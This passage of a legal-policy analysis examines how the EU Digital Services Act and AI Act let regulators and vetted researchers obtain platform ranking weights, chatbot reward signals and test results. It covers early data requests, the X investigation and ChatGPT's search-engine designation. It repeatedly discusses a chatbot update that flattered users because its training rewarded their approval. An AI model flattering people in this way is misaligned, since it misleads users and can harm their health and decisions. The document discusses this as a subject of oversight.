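Researchers could not use Article 40(4) until detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. The European Commission set out these rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act. A request goes through the following steps.

1. **Finding the data.** Each company publishes a catalogue of the data researchers may request and suggests how it could provide access. The catalogue needn't be complete, and researchers may ask for data it doesn't list.
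2. **Applying.** The lead researcher applies through an online portal, either to the regulator in the company's EU home country or to the one in the researcher's own country. The Act calls these regulators Digital Services Coordinators. The application must show that the researchers belong to a research organization and are independent of commercial interests. It must also disclose their funding, justify the data requested, describe how they will protect it and commit them to publishing their results free of charge.
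3. **Approval.** The home-country coordinator always makes the decision. It has 80 working days to approve the application or give reasons for refusing, and can take longer in justified cases. Approval makes the applicants "vetted researchers" for that project only.
4. **The reasoned request.** The coordinator sends the company a formal request that sets the dates and conditions of access. It also publishes a summary on the portal.
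5. **Objections.** The company has 15 days to ask for changes, on one of two grounds. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that providing access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information. It must propose an alternative. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide.
6. **Mediation.** A company that disagrees with this decision has five working days to ask for mediation, at its own expense. The coordinator can decline. If it accepts, the two sides have 20 working days from the request to appoint a mediator and begin, and the talks can last up to 40 more. If they fail, the coordinator's decision stands.
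7. **Access.** The company sends the data to the researchers or lets them analyse it in a secure environment that they can't copy it out of. It must also provide the documentation they need to understand the data, and it can't forbid standard analytical tools unless the reasoned request does so.

If everyone used the full time allowed, the process would take nearly eight months from the application to the end of mediation. A researcher studying a change as brief as the GPT-4o update would need the company to have kept the old settings and test results. The Commission can order a company to keep them in advance, but Article 40 doesn't give researchers that power.

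*Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* explains that researchers based outside the EU can in principle qualify for data access, but their research must concern risks in the EU.

### Whether researchers can ask about objectives

Recital 13 of the delegated act gives examples of data that researchers may request. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain a law but don't create duties. The examples include data from tests of new features before their deployment, including the results of A/B tests, and "data related to content recommendations, including data used to personalise recommendations". The recital doesn't mention the design of recommender systems, ranking weights or optimization objectives.

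A researcher could reasonably argue that weights are "data related to content recommendations". A weight is a number in a configuration file, so it is data on any ordinary reading, and the recital presents its list as current examples that may change. The platform's best reply would be that Article 40 treats data and explanations separately, because paragraph 3 lets regulators demand an explanation of a system's design while paragraph 4 entitles researchers only to data. The researcher probably has the better argument, though neither side can cite a decision on it.

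The duty to supply documentation may also help, since Article 15 of the delegated act mentions codebooks, changelogs and architectural documentation. If researchers obtained the results of an experiment in which a platform changed how heavily it weights replies, they could hardly interpret them without knowing the old and new weights and which outcome the company had treated as success. That outcome is close to the objective itself. A company could object that disclosing such documents would expose its service to attack, but it would then have to notify the coordinator and, where possible, offer an alternative.

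Researchers must connect any data they request to a systemic risk. Asking whether the weight on watch time pushes teenagers towards videos about self-harm should be enough, but asking what the feed maximizes is not enough on its own. Requesting A/B test results on the self-harm question would also be a good way to learn what the company knew, because it may already have measured the effect.

### Requests since October 2025

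Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They wanted to study how paid influencers and live streaming on TikTok might have amplified candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election, and asked for data including reported content and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, refused on 19 February 2026. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) report that their application failed five of the seven conditions.

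One minor reason was that the applicants, who both work full time at universities, failed to prove this because their documents weren't in an official language of the authority making the decision. They had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but the Dutch assessment was only a non-binding opinion and the procedure ran under Irish law. The other, more substantial reasons concerned commercial independence, data security, the justification for the data and time frames, and the plans for publishing results.

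Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this, and conclude that an application is closer to a legal filing by a university than to a grant proposal by a researcher. They also applied before much of the official guidance existed. Since the application failed at the regulator, TikTok never had to decide whether to object, so the case does not show how a company would respond to a request for its ranking data.

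Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms, and the topics included AI features. The Commission said the roundtable was meant to help launch the first requests to companies, which suggests that no company had yet received one. Most applications will end up in Ireland, where most of the largest services have their EU base. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, had not yet used its power to request data when the Irish law firm Matheson wrote *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, after the regulator issued its February guidance.

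AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based organization that investigates automated systems, also applied in the first week. Its request concerns AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google places above its search results. According to *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, the organization wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many read the summary and stay on Google. It fears that publishers will lose the traffic that pays for reliable information. AlgorithmWatch sent the request to the German coordinator for assessment.

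The request covers the effects of AI Overviews, not what Google optimizes them to do. Visits to other websites could fall whether Google designed the summaries to keep people on its own pages or only to answer questions quickly. To tell which, researchers would need the measures Google used to judge the feature in its own tests. The recital's reference to A/B results seems to allow them to request these measures.

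AlgorithmWatch also wrote that it was a mystery whether and how Google had assessed the risks before launching the feature in Europe. The Commission confirmed that Google had submitted a risk assessment before the EU launch and that the Commission was reviewing it, according to MLex's *Google’s AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU’s DSA*.

### Access to public data

Article 40(12) has produced more enforcement, although it gives access only to data that is already publicly visible. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* gives two examples, a library of public posts and an interface through which a researcher's software can retrieve them. With enough posts, a researcher can examine which kinds spread furthest. In October 2025 AlgorithmWatch, the Mozilla Foundation and others asked several platforms for daily lists of the most viral posts in each EU country (AlgorithmWatch,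 *Reality check and a special present*, 2025). Such lists would show what a ranking system favours in practice, but not whether the company intended it.

Platforms had been making this kind of research harder for years. Goanta and Iamnitchi mention X's high fees, Meta's closure of its CrowdTangle monitoring tool and gaps in the data from TikTok's research interface. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) attributes part of the wider trend to the AI race, because platforms don't want competing developers to train models on their data without permission.

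The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, its first fine under the Digital Services Act, partly for breaching Article 40(12). According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, X's procedures for researchers were full of obstacles, and researchers could no longer obtain data independently. The other grounds were X's misleading blue checkmarks and its inadequate advertising archive.

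X then promised to screen applications faster, provide public data free of charge and stop using its terms to prohibit eligible researchers from scraping (automatically collecting) posts from its pages. X has six months to make the changes and then submit an independent audit, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), dated 16 July. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators, had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit measures, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points.

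On 24 October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found similar problems at Meta and TikTok, whose burdensome procedures often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. TikTok replied that loosening its safeguards could conflict with EU data protection law. This objection is serious where posts reveal people's politics or health, but it doesn't explain why the data researchers do receive should be incomplete. The Commission has since accepted commitments from Meta, but they concern how users report content and challenge moderation decisions, a separate part of the same findings (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

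### The investigation of X's recommender

The Commission's investigation of X is the best example of regulators using their powers on a ranking system. The Commission opened proceedings in December 2023. On 17 January 2025, it demanded internal documentation about X's recommender system and any recent changes to it by 15 February. It also ordered X to preserve documents about future changes to the system's design and functioning until the end of 2025, and asked for access to some of X's commercial interfaces to examine content moderation and how accounts go viral.

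These measures can provide information that a code release does not. Internal documents might explain why X chose its weights, which the published configuration does not. The preservation order requires X to keep records of a system it changes constantly. The Commission can use direct access to data about posts to compare X's account of its ranking with what happens on the service.

By January 2026, users had been asking Grok, the chatbot built into X, to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualized images. That month the Commission extended the preservation order to the end of 2026. On 26 January it opened a separate investigation into Grok's deployment on X and widened the 2023 proceedings to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced all the systemic risks of its recommender systems, including the risks of switching to a Grok-based one.

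The ranking model in the code X published that month borrows its architecture from Grok, but it predicts likes and replies and is not a chatbot. Questions about its objective concern predicted engagement and weights, not the reward signals xAI used to train the Grok chatbot. If the Commission asked about those signals, that would belong in the separate Grok investigation.

The Commission can ask a very large platform for its risk assessments. Article 34 requires the platform to assess its systemic risks every year, and before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The assessment must consider how the design of the platform's recommender systems affects those risks, and the company must keep the supporting documents for at least three years. If X's new ranking model counted as such a feature, X should have an assessment from before the launch that discusses the design.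 X could argue that the model didn't count because it replaced only the part that makes predictions, and the final score was still a weighted sum.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, although X had built it into the platform. One of the reports classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". A company that decides which systems to assess can leave out the most important one, and the public version of its report may not show the omission.

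On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle treated the Grok investigation as undecided and noted that the US administration was pressing Europe to scale back enforcement. The December 2025 fine came from the 2023 proceedings but didn't concern ranking. After nearly three years, the Commission does not appear to have published a finding on X's recommender or any of the documents it demanded. The public knows about X's weights only from X's own releases. The Commission may know far more, but outsiders can't judge whether it asked for the right documents or understood what it received.

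### The trade-secret objection

Companies object that ranking weights, reward signals and experiment results are trade secrets. Under the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, information qualifies if it is secret, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Unpublished weights will usually meet this test. For example, if a platform spent a year testing weights for copied links and found one that kept users noticeably longer, a competitor that saw the results could skip those tests.

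But being a trade secret doesn't by itself exempt information from disclosure. The directive protects companies against people who acquire or use their secrets unlawfully, and it leaves in place laws that require companies, in the public interest, to disclose information to the public or to authorities. Whether a company must disclose a secret therefore depends on how the disclosure law treats secrets.

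Under Article 40(5) of the Digital Services Act, a company can ask for changes to a data request only when the request is made for researchers, so it can't use this right to contest a request from the Commission. Regulators must take due account of trade secrets, but this duty mainly affects how they handle and publish the information.

A company that objects to a researcher's request on confidentiality grounds must argue that access would cause "significant vulnerabilities" in the protection of its confidential information. Showing that the data is a trade secret is not enough. The coordinator then considers whether the company has substantiated its claim, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the conditions of access would prevent it. The European Commission states in the delegated act that commercial considerations should not lead to automatic refusal, but are a reason to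 change how the company provides access, for example by adding security and confidentiality requirements.

If researchers asked for those tests of copied links, the platform might propose that they view the results in a secure environment and sign a non-disclosure agreement. That would address most of the worry about competitors, but it could prevent the researchers from publishing the weight, even though they had promised to publish their results. Goanta and Iamnitchi foresee that other academics won't be able to check findings based on data that only one team may see. A company can also offer different data that it considers sufficient for the research, and the coordinator may lack the technical knowledge to tell whether the substitute leaves out the important part. It would then be sensible for the coordinator to consult independent experts, which it is allowed to do.

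The EU Court of Justice ruled on a similar conflict on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness too low. She asked for an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Dun & Bradstreet invoked trade secrecy.

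The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it, but an explanation of how different personal data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case. A country can't have a general rule that excludes access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

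The judgment supports Article 40's approach, in which an independent authority sees the company's reasons and decides. It also makes a blanket claim of secrecy much harder to defend in EU law. However, it doesn't give users a right to learn what their feeds are optimized for. The GDPR provision covers automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing credit, and the order of posts in a feed will seldom qualify. Even when it does, the kind of explanation the court suggested could omit the objective, just as a platform's published main parameters can.

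### Chatbots built into large services

Article 40(3) applies more clearly to chatbots than Article 27 does. It covers "algorithmic systems", of which recommender systems are only one example, so it doesn't matter whether a generated answer counts as an item that the service selects or ranks. The reward signals used in post-training are part of a chatbot's design, and comparing two candidate versions is part of its testing. If a designated service had released something like the GPT-4o update, a regulator could have asked how much weight the thumbs-up signal had and what the A/B tests measured.

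The chatbot must first belong to the designated service. Vergnolle examined the three forms in which Grok is available and concluded that it is either part of X's own service or a related system, so X should have included it in its risk assessments. If the Commission agrees, it would have a good basis for asking how xAI trained the chatbot. X might reply that another company in the same group trained it and holds the records. The Commission should give that reply little weight, because X chose to offer the model to its users and has to assess the risks of doing so.

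Researchers would have a harder time. The delegated act's examples don't mention reward signals or the data used to train a language model, although the list is open-ended. Researchers would also need to connect their request to a systemic risk, such as harm to users' mental health from a chatbot that flatters them. On 17 February 2024, before the delegated act existed, AlgorithmWatch requested data on the use of chatbots ahead of that year's European Parliament elections, then waited 20 months for the procedure to come into effect. For a chatbot that people use on its own website or app, such as ChatGPT, both routes depend on whether the Commission designates the service.

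## ChatGPT's designation as a very large online search engine

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, the same category as Google Search. It was the first AI chatbot to come under the Digital Services Act's strictest rules, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). The extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies a company, and OpenAI must comply by January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has therefore not yet had to submit a risk assessment or answer a researcher's request, so the designation's effects have to be inferred mostly from the text of the Act.

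### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

The Act defines an online search engine as a service that lets users perform "searches of, in principle, all websites" on any subject and returns results in any format, so they don't have to be a list. Six months before the designation, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT meets this definition when it searches the web. ChatGPT detects that a prompt calls for a search, then writes a summary of what it finds, with links. They cite Recital 119 of the AI Act, which describes a chatbot that works this way as a possible search engine.

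OpenAI reported that ChatGPT search averaged about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU*. That is more than three times the 45 million threshold, and up from 120.4 million in the previous six months. The figure counts only people who used search, whom *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) calls a slice of ChatGPT's users in the EU. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 figure that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of prompts.

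The Commission's public reasoning is very brief. It calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and concludes that it qualifies as a search engine. Tobias Mast of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research noted on 3 September that the Commission had not published the decision itself. In Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026), Mast considers the classification reasonable but adds that lawmakers designed the Act for services that carry other people's content, while chatbots also create their own.

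The Commission could have designated ChatGPT as a platform instead. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that OpenAI might have welcomed this, because the law generally shields platforms from liability for what their users upload. The label would also have implied that a model's answers are someone else's content. Before the designation, a Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

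OpenAI could have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* notes that Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando challenged their designations. OpenAI does not appear to have challenged its designation, though the court takes some weeks to publish new cases. The time limit is two months and ten days from notification, so it probably ran out in the second week of November.

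OpenAI would have had little hope of overturning the designation by disputing its user numbers. It has published a figure above 45 million, as Amazon had before its own designation, and the court rejected Amazon's challenge (*Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission*, 2025). OpenAI could have contested ChatGPT's classification as a search engine, but Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the company's transparency reports have treated ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024.

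### Which duties apply

The table covers the duties most relevant to optimization objectives. It follows the text published by the Council of the European Union, except for the explanation of algorithmic systems, where the final wording added search engines.

| Duty | Applies to ChatGPT? | Who sees the result | What it could show about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34) | Yes | Regulators, and later the public in a report on the results | Whether OpenAI treats its reward signals as a source of risk |
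| Reduce those risks (Article 35) | Yes | The same | Changes to rewards or to tests before release |
| Annual independent audit (Article 37) | Yes | The same | Whether an outside firm checked OpenAI's account |
| Explain algorithmic systems (Article 40(3)) | Yes, on request | Regulators only | Reward signals, their weights and test results |
| Give data to vetted researchers (Article 40(4)) | Yes, on request | The approved researchers | Records that bear on a systemic risk |
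| Publish the main parameters (Article 27) | Apparently not | Users of online platforms | Nothing |

Article 27 requires a public explanation only from online platforms, so ChatGPT's users don't get one. Lorente and Gardhouse identify a possible exception in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users can configure and share. If the Commission treated that part of the service as a platform, OpenAI would have to explain how it recommends custom GPTs, but not how it trained the underlying model.

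Article 34 is more promising. The risks a company must assess include serious negative consequences for a person's "physical and mental well-being". Sycophancy fits easily, since OpenAI itself linked the April 2025 update to concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. A serious assessment would have to consider what makes ChatGPT flatter people, and the reward signals are an obvious place to look. The company must also consider how its algorithmic systems and its "data related practices" influence each risk. Training on users' ratings is arguably such a practice. But the article doesn't mention objectives, so OpenAI could describe its tests for sycophancy in detail and still say very little about its rewards.

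The timing of the assessments is also a weakness. The first is due by the date the duties begin, and later ones are due annually. In between, OpenAI would need a new assessment only before deploying "functionalities" likely to have a critical impact on the risks. An update like the one in April 2025 might not have counted, because OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and could have argued that a retrained model with the same features isn't a new functionality.

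Article 35 requires measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. It lists possibilities, including testing and adapting algorithmic systems and strengthening a company's internal testing and documentation. To reduce sycophancy, OpenAI could give less weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or refuse to release a model that fails a sycophancy test even if users like it. The company chooses the measure, but the Commission can still find it ineffective. To judge that, the Commission would probably have to look at the rewards used to train the model.

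Under Article 42, a company must send its risk report to regulators promptly but can delay publication until three months after it receives the related audit report. If OpenAI's first audit report arrives a year after the duties begin, the public may not see the report on its January 2027 risk assessment until the spring of 2028. By then, OpenAI will probably have replaced the models the report describes. The company can remove confidential information from the public version if it gives regulators the full text and its reasons. It would very likely remove the weights of its reward signals.

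Advertising is another reason to look at product metrics, because it gives OpenAI a stronger incentive to choose between versions of ChatGPT by how much time people spend in it. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI announced, a few weeks before the designation, that advertisers across Europe would be able to place ads in ChatGPT. OpenAI must now include its advertising system in the risk assessment and publish a searchable archive of ads. The archive will show who paid for each ad and how many people it reached, but not whether OpenAI has begun to choose between versions by time spent.

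### Whether the designation reaches ordinary chat

All of these duties depend on how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan, citing a Politico report, describes it as too narrow to cover most conversations. The Act should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply when the user then discusses whom to vote for, although misinformation could easily come up there. MLex reported that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether search and conversation are one service or two, and whether treating them as two would leave gaps.

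Vermeulen and Lemoine think Article 34(1) may cover the chat function as a related system, since it applies to risks from the design or functioning of a service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". The Commission's announcement similarly refers to new powers to examine the functionalities behind the designated services and, "where applicable, any related system", but it doesn't identify any such system.

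The Commission's earlier designations suggest a narrower reading. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social networking component, not its messaging service. WhatsApp is a closer parallel because the Commission called it a "hybrid service" too. The European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) bases the designation on Channels, a feature for broadcasting to large audiences. The Commission first checked how many people used Channels, as distinct from private messages, according to Agence Europe's *WhatsApp named 26th Very Large Online Platform by DSA*. It also said private messaging was entirely outside the Act, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission designates Whatsapp as a VLOP under the DSA* reports.

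OpenAI could argue that the Commission should treat ChatGPT like WhatsApp, where it separated Channels from messaging. On this argument, the designated service is search, because the Commission relied on a count of search users, and the rest of ChatGPT is a neighbouring feature. If every neighbouring feature were a related system, the Commission would have had no reason to make that separation for WhatsApp.

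However, two differences between ChatGPT and WhatsApp weaken the analogy. WhatsApp's private messages are communications between people, which the Act deliberately excludes. A conversation with ChatGPT is between one person and a company's product, so that reason for exclusion doesn't apply. The two parts of WhatsApp are also easy to tell apart, since a user either opens a channel or writes to a friend. In ChatGPT, the model itself triggers searches, and may do so for one reply in a conversation and not for the next.

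Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that ChatGPT works as a search engine even when it doesn't search the web. In their view, the knowledge stored in a model trained on much of the internet serves the same purpose as a search index, and people use it to meet the same need for information. This is hard to reconcile with the definition, because a model that answers from its training isn't performing searches of websites, and the recital they rely on describes a chatbot that does. Their argument also fits some uses, such as asking for the capital of Mongolia, much better than others, such as telling ChatGPT about a divorce.

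Post-training is easier to bring under Article 34 than chat is. If a user asks ChatGPT to search for evidence that people can safely stop taking antidepressants overnight, the model chooses the search terms, picks pages from the results and summarizes them. If its training rewarded users' approval too heavily, it might favour pages that support what the user hopes to hear. The reward signal would then cause harm in the search function, which the designation certainly covers, so OpenAI would have to consider that signal even if ordinary chat were entirely outside the Act.

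OpenAI might reply that a reward model isn't a "relevant algorithmic system" because it runs only during training. Recital 118 of the AI Act gives this reply some support, since it summarizes the duty as covering the design of algorithmic systems "used in the service". But the language model is used in the service, and post-training is a large part of how OpenAI designs its behaviour. Article 34 of the DSA refers to risks from "design" as well as functioning, and it would be strange if a chatbot's design did not include the process that determines how it answers.

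OpenAI would have a better reply if it trains a separate model for search, or gives the shared model separate rewards for search tasks. It could then try to limit its assessment to that model or those rewards. Outsiders can't tell how much the search training overlaps with the rest, but the Commission can ask under Article 40(3).

The Commission will therefore probably be able to examine reward signals on either reading, at least where they affect answers based on a search. It is less certain which harms it can take into account. Under the narrow reading, OpenAI could leave out harm to a user who confides in ChatGPT every night for months without triggering a search. Much of the concern about the April 2025 update involved conversations of that kind.

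### A researcher asks about thumbs ratings

Suppose that in 2027 a psychologist at a Dutch university wants to know whether OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings in the reward for the current version of ChatGPT. She applies for vetted status under Article 40(4), and Coimisiún na Meán decides on her application because OpenAI's EU business is in Ireland. She meets the conditions on affiliation, funding and data security, which don't depend on what she wants to study.

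Her question fails as it stands because it isn't about a systemic risk. She could instead propose to study whether rewarding approval makes ChatGPT confirm users' false beliefs about their health. Public health and mental well-being are on the Act's list of risks. The Act also allows research into whether a company's measures against a risk are adequate. If OpenAI stated in a published risk report that it had reduced sycophancy by changing its training, she could ask for records to test that statement. Her request would then have a stronger basis, but she may have to wait until 2028 for the report.

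She must then show that the risk comes from the designated service, a related system or how people use the service. A study of ordinary conversations would directly raise the dispute about chat. A study of how ChatGPT answers health questions when it searches the web would largely avoid that dispute, but it would leave out the long personal conversations that may interest her most. Coimisiún na Meán would have to decide whether the study meets this requirement before sending OpenAI a request. The scope of the designation is not one of the two grounds on which a company can ask for changes to a request, so OpenAI would have to raise it another way, perhaps by challenging the regulator's decision in an Irish court.

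Researchers can get data but not explanations, so they should request existing records, such as the configuration listing the reward signals and their weights for three named releases, and each release's sycophancy test results. OpenAI could still call this a request for an explanation, and it's hard to predict how the regulator would rule.

Her request must also be necessary and proportionate. Asking for every rating and its conversation would expose a huge amount of personal information for little benefit, while the configuration and test results contain almost none. OpenAI might say that she doesn't need this data because anyone can measure sycophancy by giving ChatGPT test prompts. She could answer that such tests show how the model behaves but not why. A model might flatter people because of thumbs ratings, the preferences of paid raters or its memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI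 would need a different remedy for each cause.

OpenAI could then use the two grounds that the Act does allow, lack of access to the data and confidentiality. On access, it might say that its Irish company doesn't hold the training records, or that it no longer has them for older releases. Coimisiún na Meán should be sceptical of the first claim, because otherwise any corporate group could avoid the article by keeping its records abroad. On confidentiality, OpenAI would have a fair argument for withholding exact weights, which competitors could use, but a poor one for withholding whether it used thumbs ratings at all, since it has already published that fact about one update. A natural alternative for it to propose would be to confirm the list of signals and show their approximate shares in a secure environment.

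If she framed her request around search and limited it to existing records, she would have a reasonable chance of learning whether thumbs ratings were part of the reward, but a much smaller chance of being able to publish their weight.

If the regulator refused, she would gain little from the right to publicly accessible data under Article 40(12), which Vermeulen and Lemoine note now extends to ChatGPT. On X that right covers millions of posts, but most ChatGPT conversations are private. She might argue that it entitles her to send ChatGPT large numbers of automated test prompts, though answers that don't exist until someone asks for them don't fit easily into the category of publicly accessible data. The Commission could still demand an explanation under Article 40(3), without having to show that an explanation counts as data. She can suggest that it do so but can't require it.

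### What would extend the law

The Commission could designate the chat function in its own right, but would first have to classify it as a search engine or an online platform, and neither category suits a service that composes private answers. The Commission could adopt Lorente and Gardhouse's broad view of search, or treat custom GPTs as a platform. Treating them as a platform would also require a user count, and Lorente and Gardhouse note that the number of people who use custom GPTs is unknown. Either designation would make clear that OpenAI must assess the risks of more of its product, but would not require the company to tell users what it rewarded the model for.

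The Commission could act more quickly by issuing guidelines on specific risks, which Article 35(3) allows after a public consultation. The guidelines could recommend that chatbot providers list their reward signals in risk assessments, record how the weights on those signals change between releases, and state which product metrics they use to choose a version. They wouldn't be binding, but a company that ignored them would find it harder to show that its own measures were adequate. The Commission can also set detailed rules for audits under Article 37, and could require auditors to compare a company's description of its rewards with the configuration it used in training.

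The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, could go further because it wouldn't depend on whether ChatGPT is a search engine. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a directly applicable regulation and add nearly twenty new obligations on digital fairness. As of December 2026, the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal. The Digital Services Act took almost two years to get from proposal to adoption.

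*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal aimed at manipulative interfaces and addictive design. Such rules restrict what a company may do to its users and don't require it to disclose its objectives, but investigations under them could still reveal those objectives. A consumer authority investigating whether a chatbot was addictive by design would want to know whether the company had rewarded long conversations or chosen which versions to release based on how often people returned.

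It is uncertain how far the proposal would apply to chatbots. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether it would protect consumers who deal with AI agents. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* that some of its restrictions would protect only minors. An adult who relied heavily on ChatGPT might therefore gain less from the proposal than a teenager. Lawmakers can still change the text. Parliament tried in 2022 to make platforms disclose what their recommender systems were optimized for, and it could propose a similar duty that also covers the rewards used to train a chatbot.

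## The EU AI Act's duty to document what a model is designed to optimise for

In 2022 the European Parliament tried to make platforms publish the objectives of their recommender systems, but the final Digital Services Act left that requirement out. The AI Act, which the EU adopted two years later, contains a similar one. Developers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as those behind chatbots, must document "what the model is designed to optimise for". They write this documentation for regulators and don't have to publish it.

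### The wording of Annex XI

Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists the minimum contents of a model's technical documentation. Section 1, point 2(b), includes what the model is designed to optimise for, along with training methods, the key design choices and the reasons for them, and "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable".

Point 2(b) refers to the training process as a whole, so for a chatbot's model it should cover both text prediction and the reward used in post-training. A company that described only text prediction would leave out the stage that turns the model into a chatbot.

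The words "designed to" leave more room for interpretation. OpenAI's April 2025 update flattered people, though OpenAI didn't design it to. A developer in that position could describe what it hoped the training would produce, such as helpful and honest answers, or what the training software increased, which in OpenAI's case was a weighted mix of reward signals. The choice would probably depend on whether an engineer or the communications department wrote the answer. Describing what the software increased fits the text better, because "optimise" is a technical term in a technical document, but the text doesn't rule out describing what the developer hoped for.

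"Parameters" is also unclear. In machine learning, the word usually means the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, as it does where Annex XI requires the "number of parameters". No one could explain the relevance of each of several hundred billion numbers, so the word presumably means something else in point 2(b). It may mean the factors that matter most in the optimization, much like the "main parameters" of the Digital Services Act. A developer would then have to explain how much each reward signal matters. This reading is the best argument in the text for giving regulators the weights assigned to those signals, though a company could answer that "as applicable" lets it decide whether the item is relevant to its model.

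The Act requires this documentation only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". That could justify a few lines for a small translation model, but should mean more detail for the models behind the leading chatbots. Section 2 of the annex adds requirements for models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models. Their developers must describe their evaluation strategies, including criteria and metrics, and, where applicable, give a detailed description of adaptations such as "alignment and fine-tuning", which covers most of post-training.

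### Who writes the document and who can read it

Point 1(a) of *Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the provider of a model to draw up the documentation, keep it up to date and supply it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A company can be a provider wherever it is based, however many users it has and whether or not it charges them.

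The duty applies even when a company uses a model only in its own product. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that integrating a model into a product on the market generally counts as placing the model on the market too. OpenAI would therefore have to document the models behind ChatGPT even if it didn't sell them to anyone else.

The duty doesn't normally extend to feeds, because a ranking model that only estimates how likely users are to like or share a post isn't a general-purpose model. A reward model, which only predicts ratings, isn't one either, but it belongs in the documentation of the chatbot it helped to train.

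Two groups of developers can avoid the duty. Article 53 exempts developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, unless the model poses systemic risk. Anyone can run such a model and measure how often it flatters people, but the parameters don't show which training reward caused the flattery.

The other group is companies that adapt someone else's model. Suppose a start-up takes an open model and post-trains it as a companion, rewarding long conversations. It must document this only if it has changed the model enough to become the provider of a new one, and even then it must document only the modification. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model, and post-training a companion would normally take far less. A chatbot explicitly rewarded for engagement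 could therefore have no entry under point 2(b).

Companies that build products on a model receive a separate set of information under *Annex XII* of the EU AI Act. This includes the model's intended tasks, architecture, licence, input and output formats, and training data, but not what the model is designed to optimise for or the reasons for its design choices.

This omission could matter to a company building a debt-advice chatbot, which would want to know whether the developer had rewarded the model for pleasing users. Article 53(1)(b) also requires the developer to give the company enough information for a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. A tendency to agree with customers who misjudge their debts is surely a limitation, but the developer could probably comply by disclosing the tendency without explaining its cause.

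### How much detail the Code of Practice expects

A developer can use the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that it complies. The transparency chapter, one of three, includes a Model Documentation Form that signatories may fill in. Oliver and Bommasani chaired the working group on transparency. The form's entries most relevant to reward signals are listed below.

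| Entry in the form | Expected length | Who may receive it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|---|
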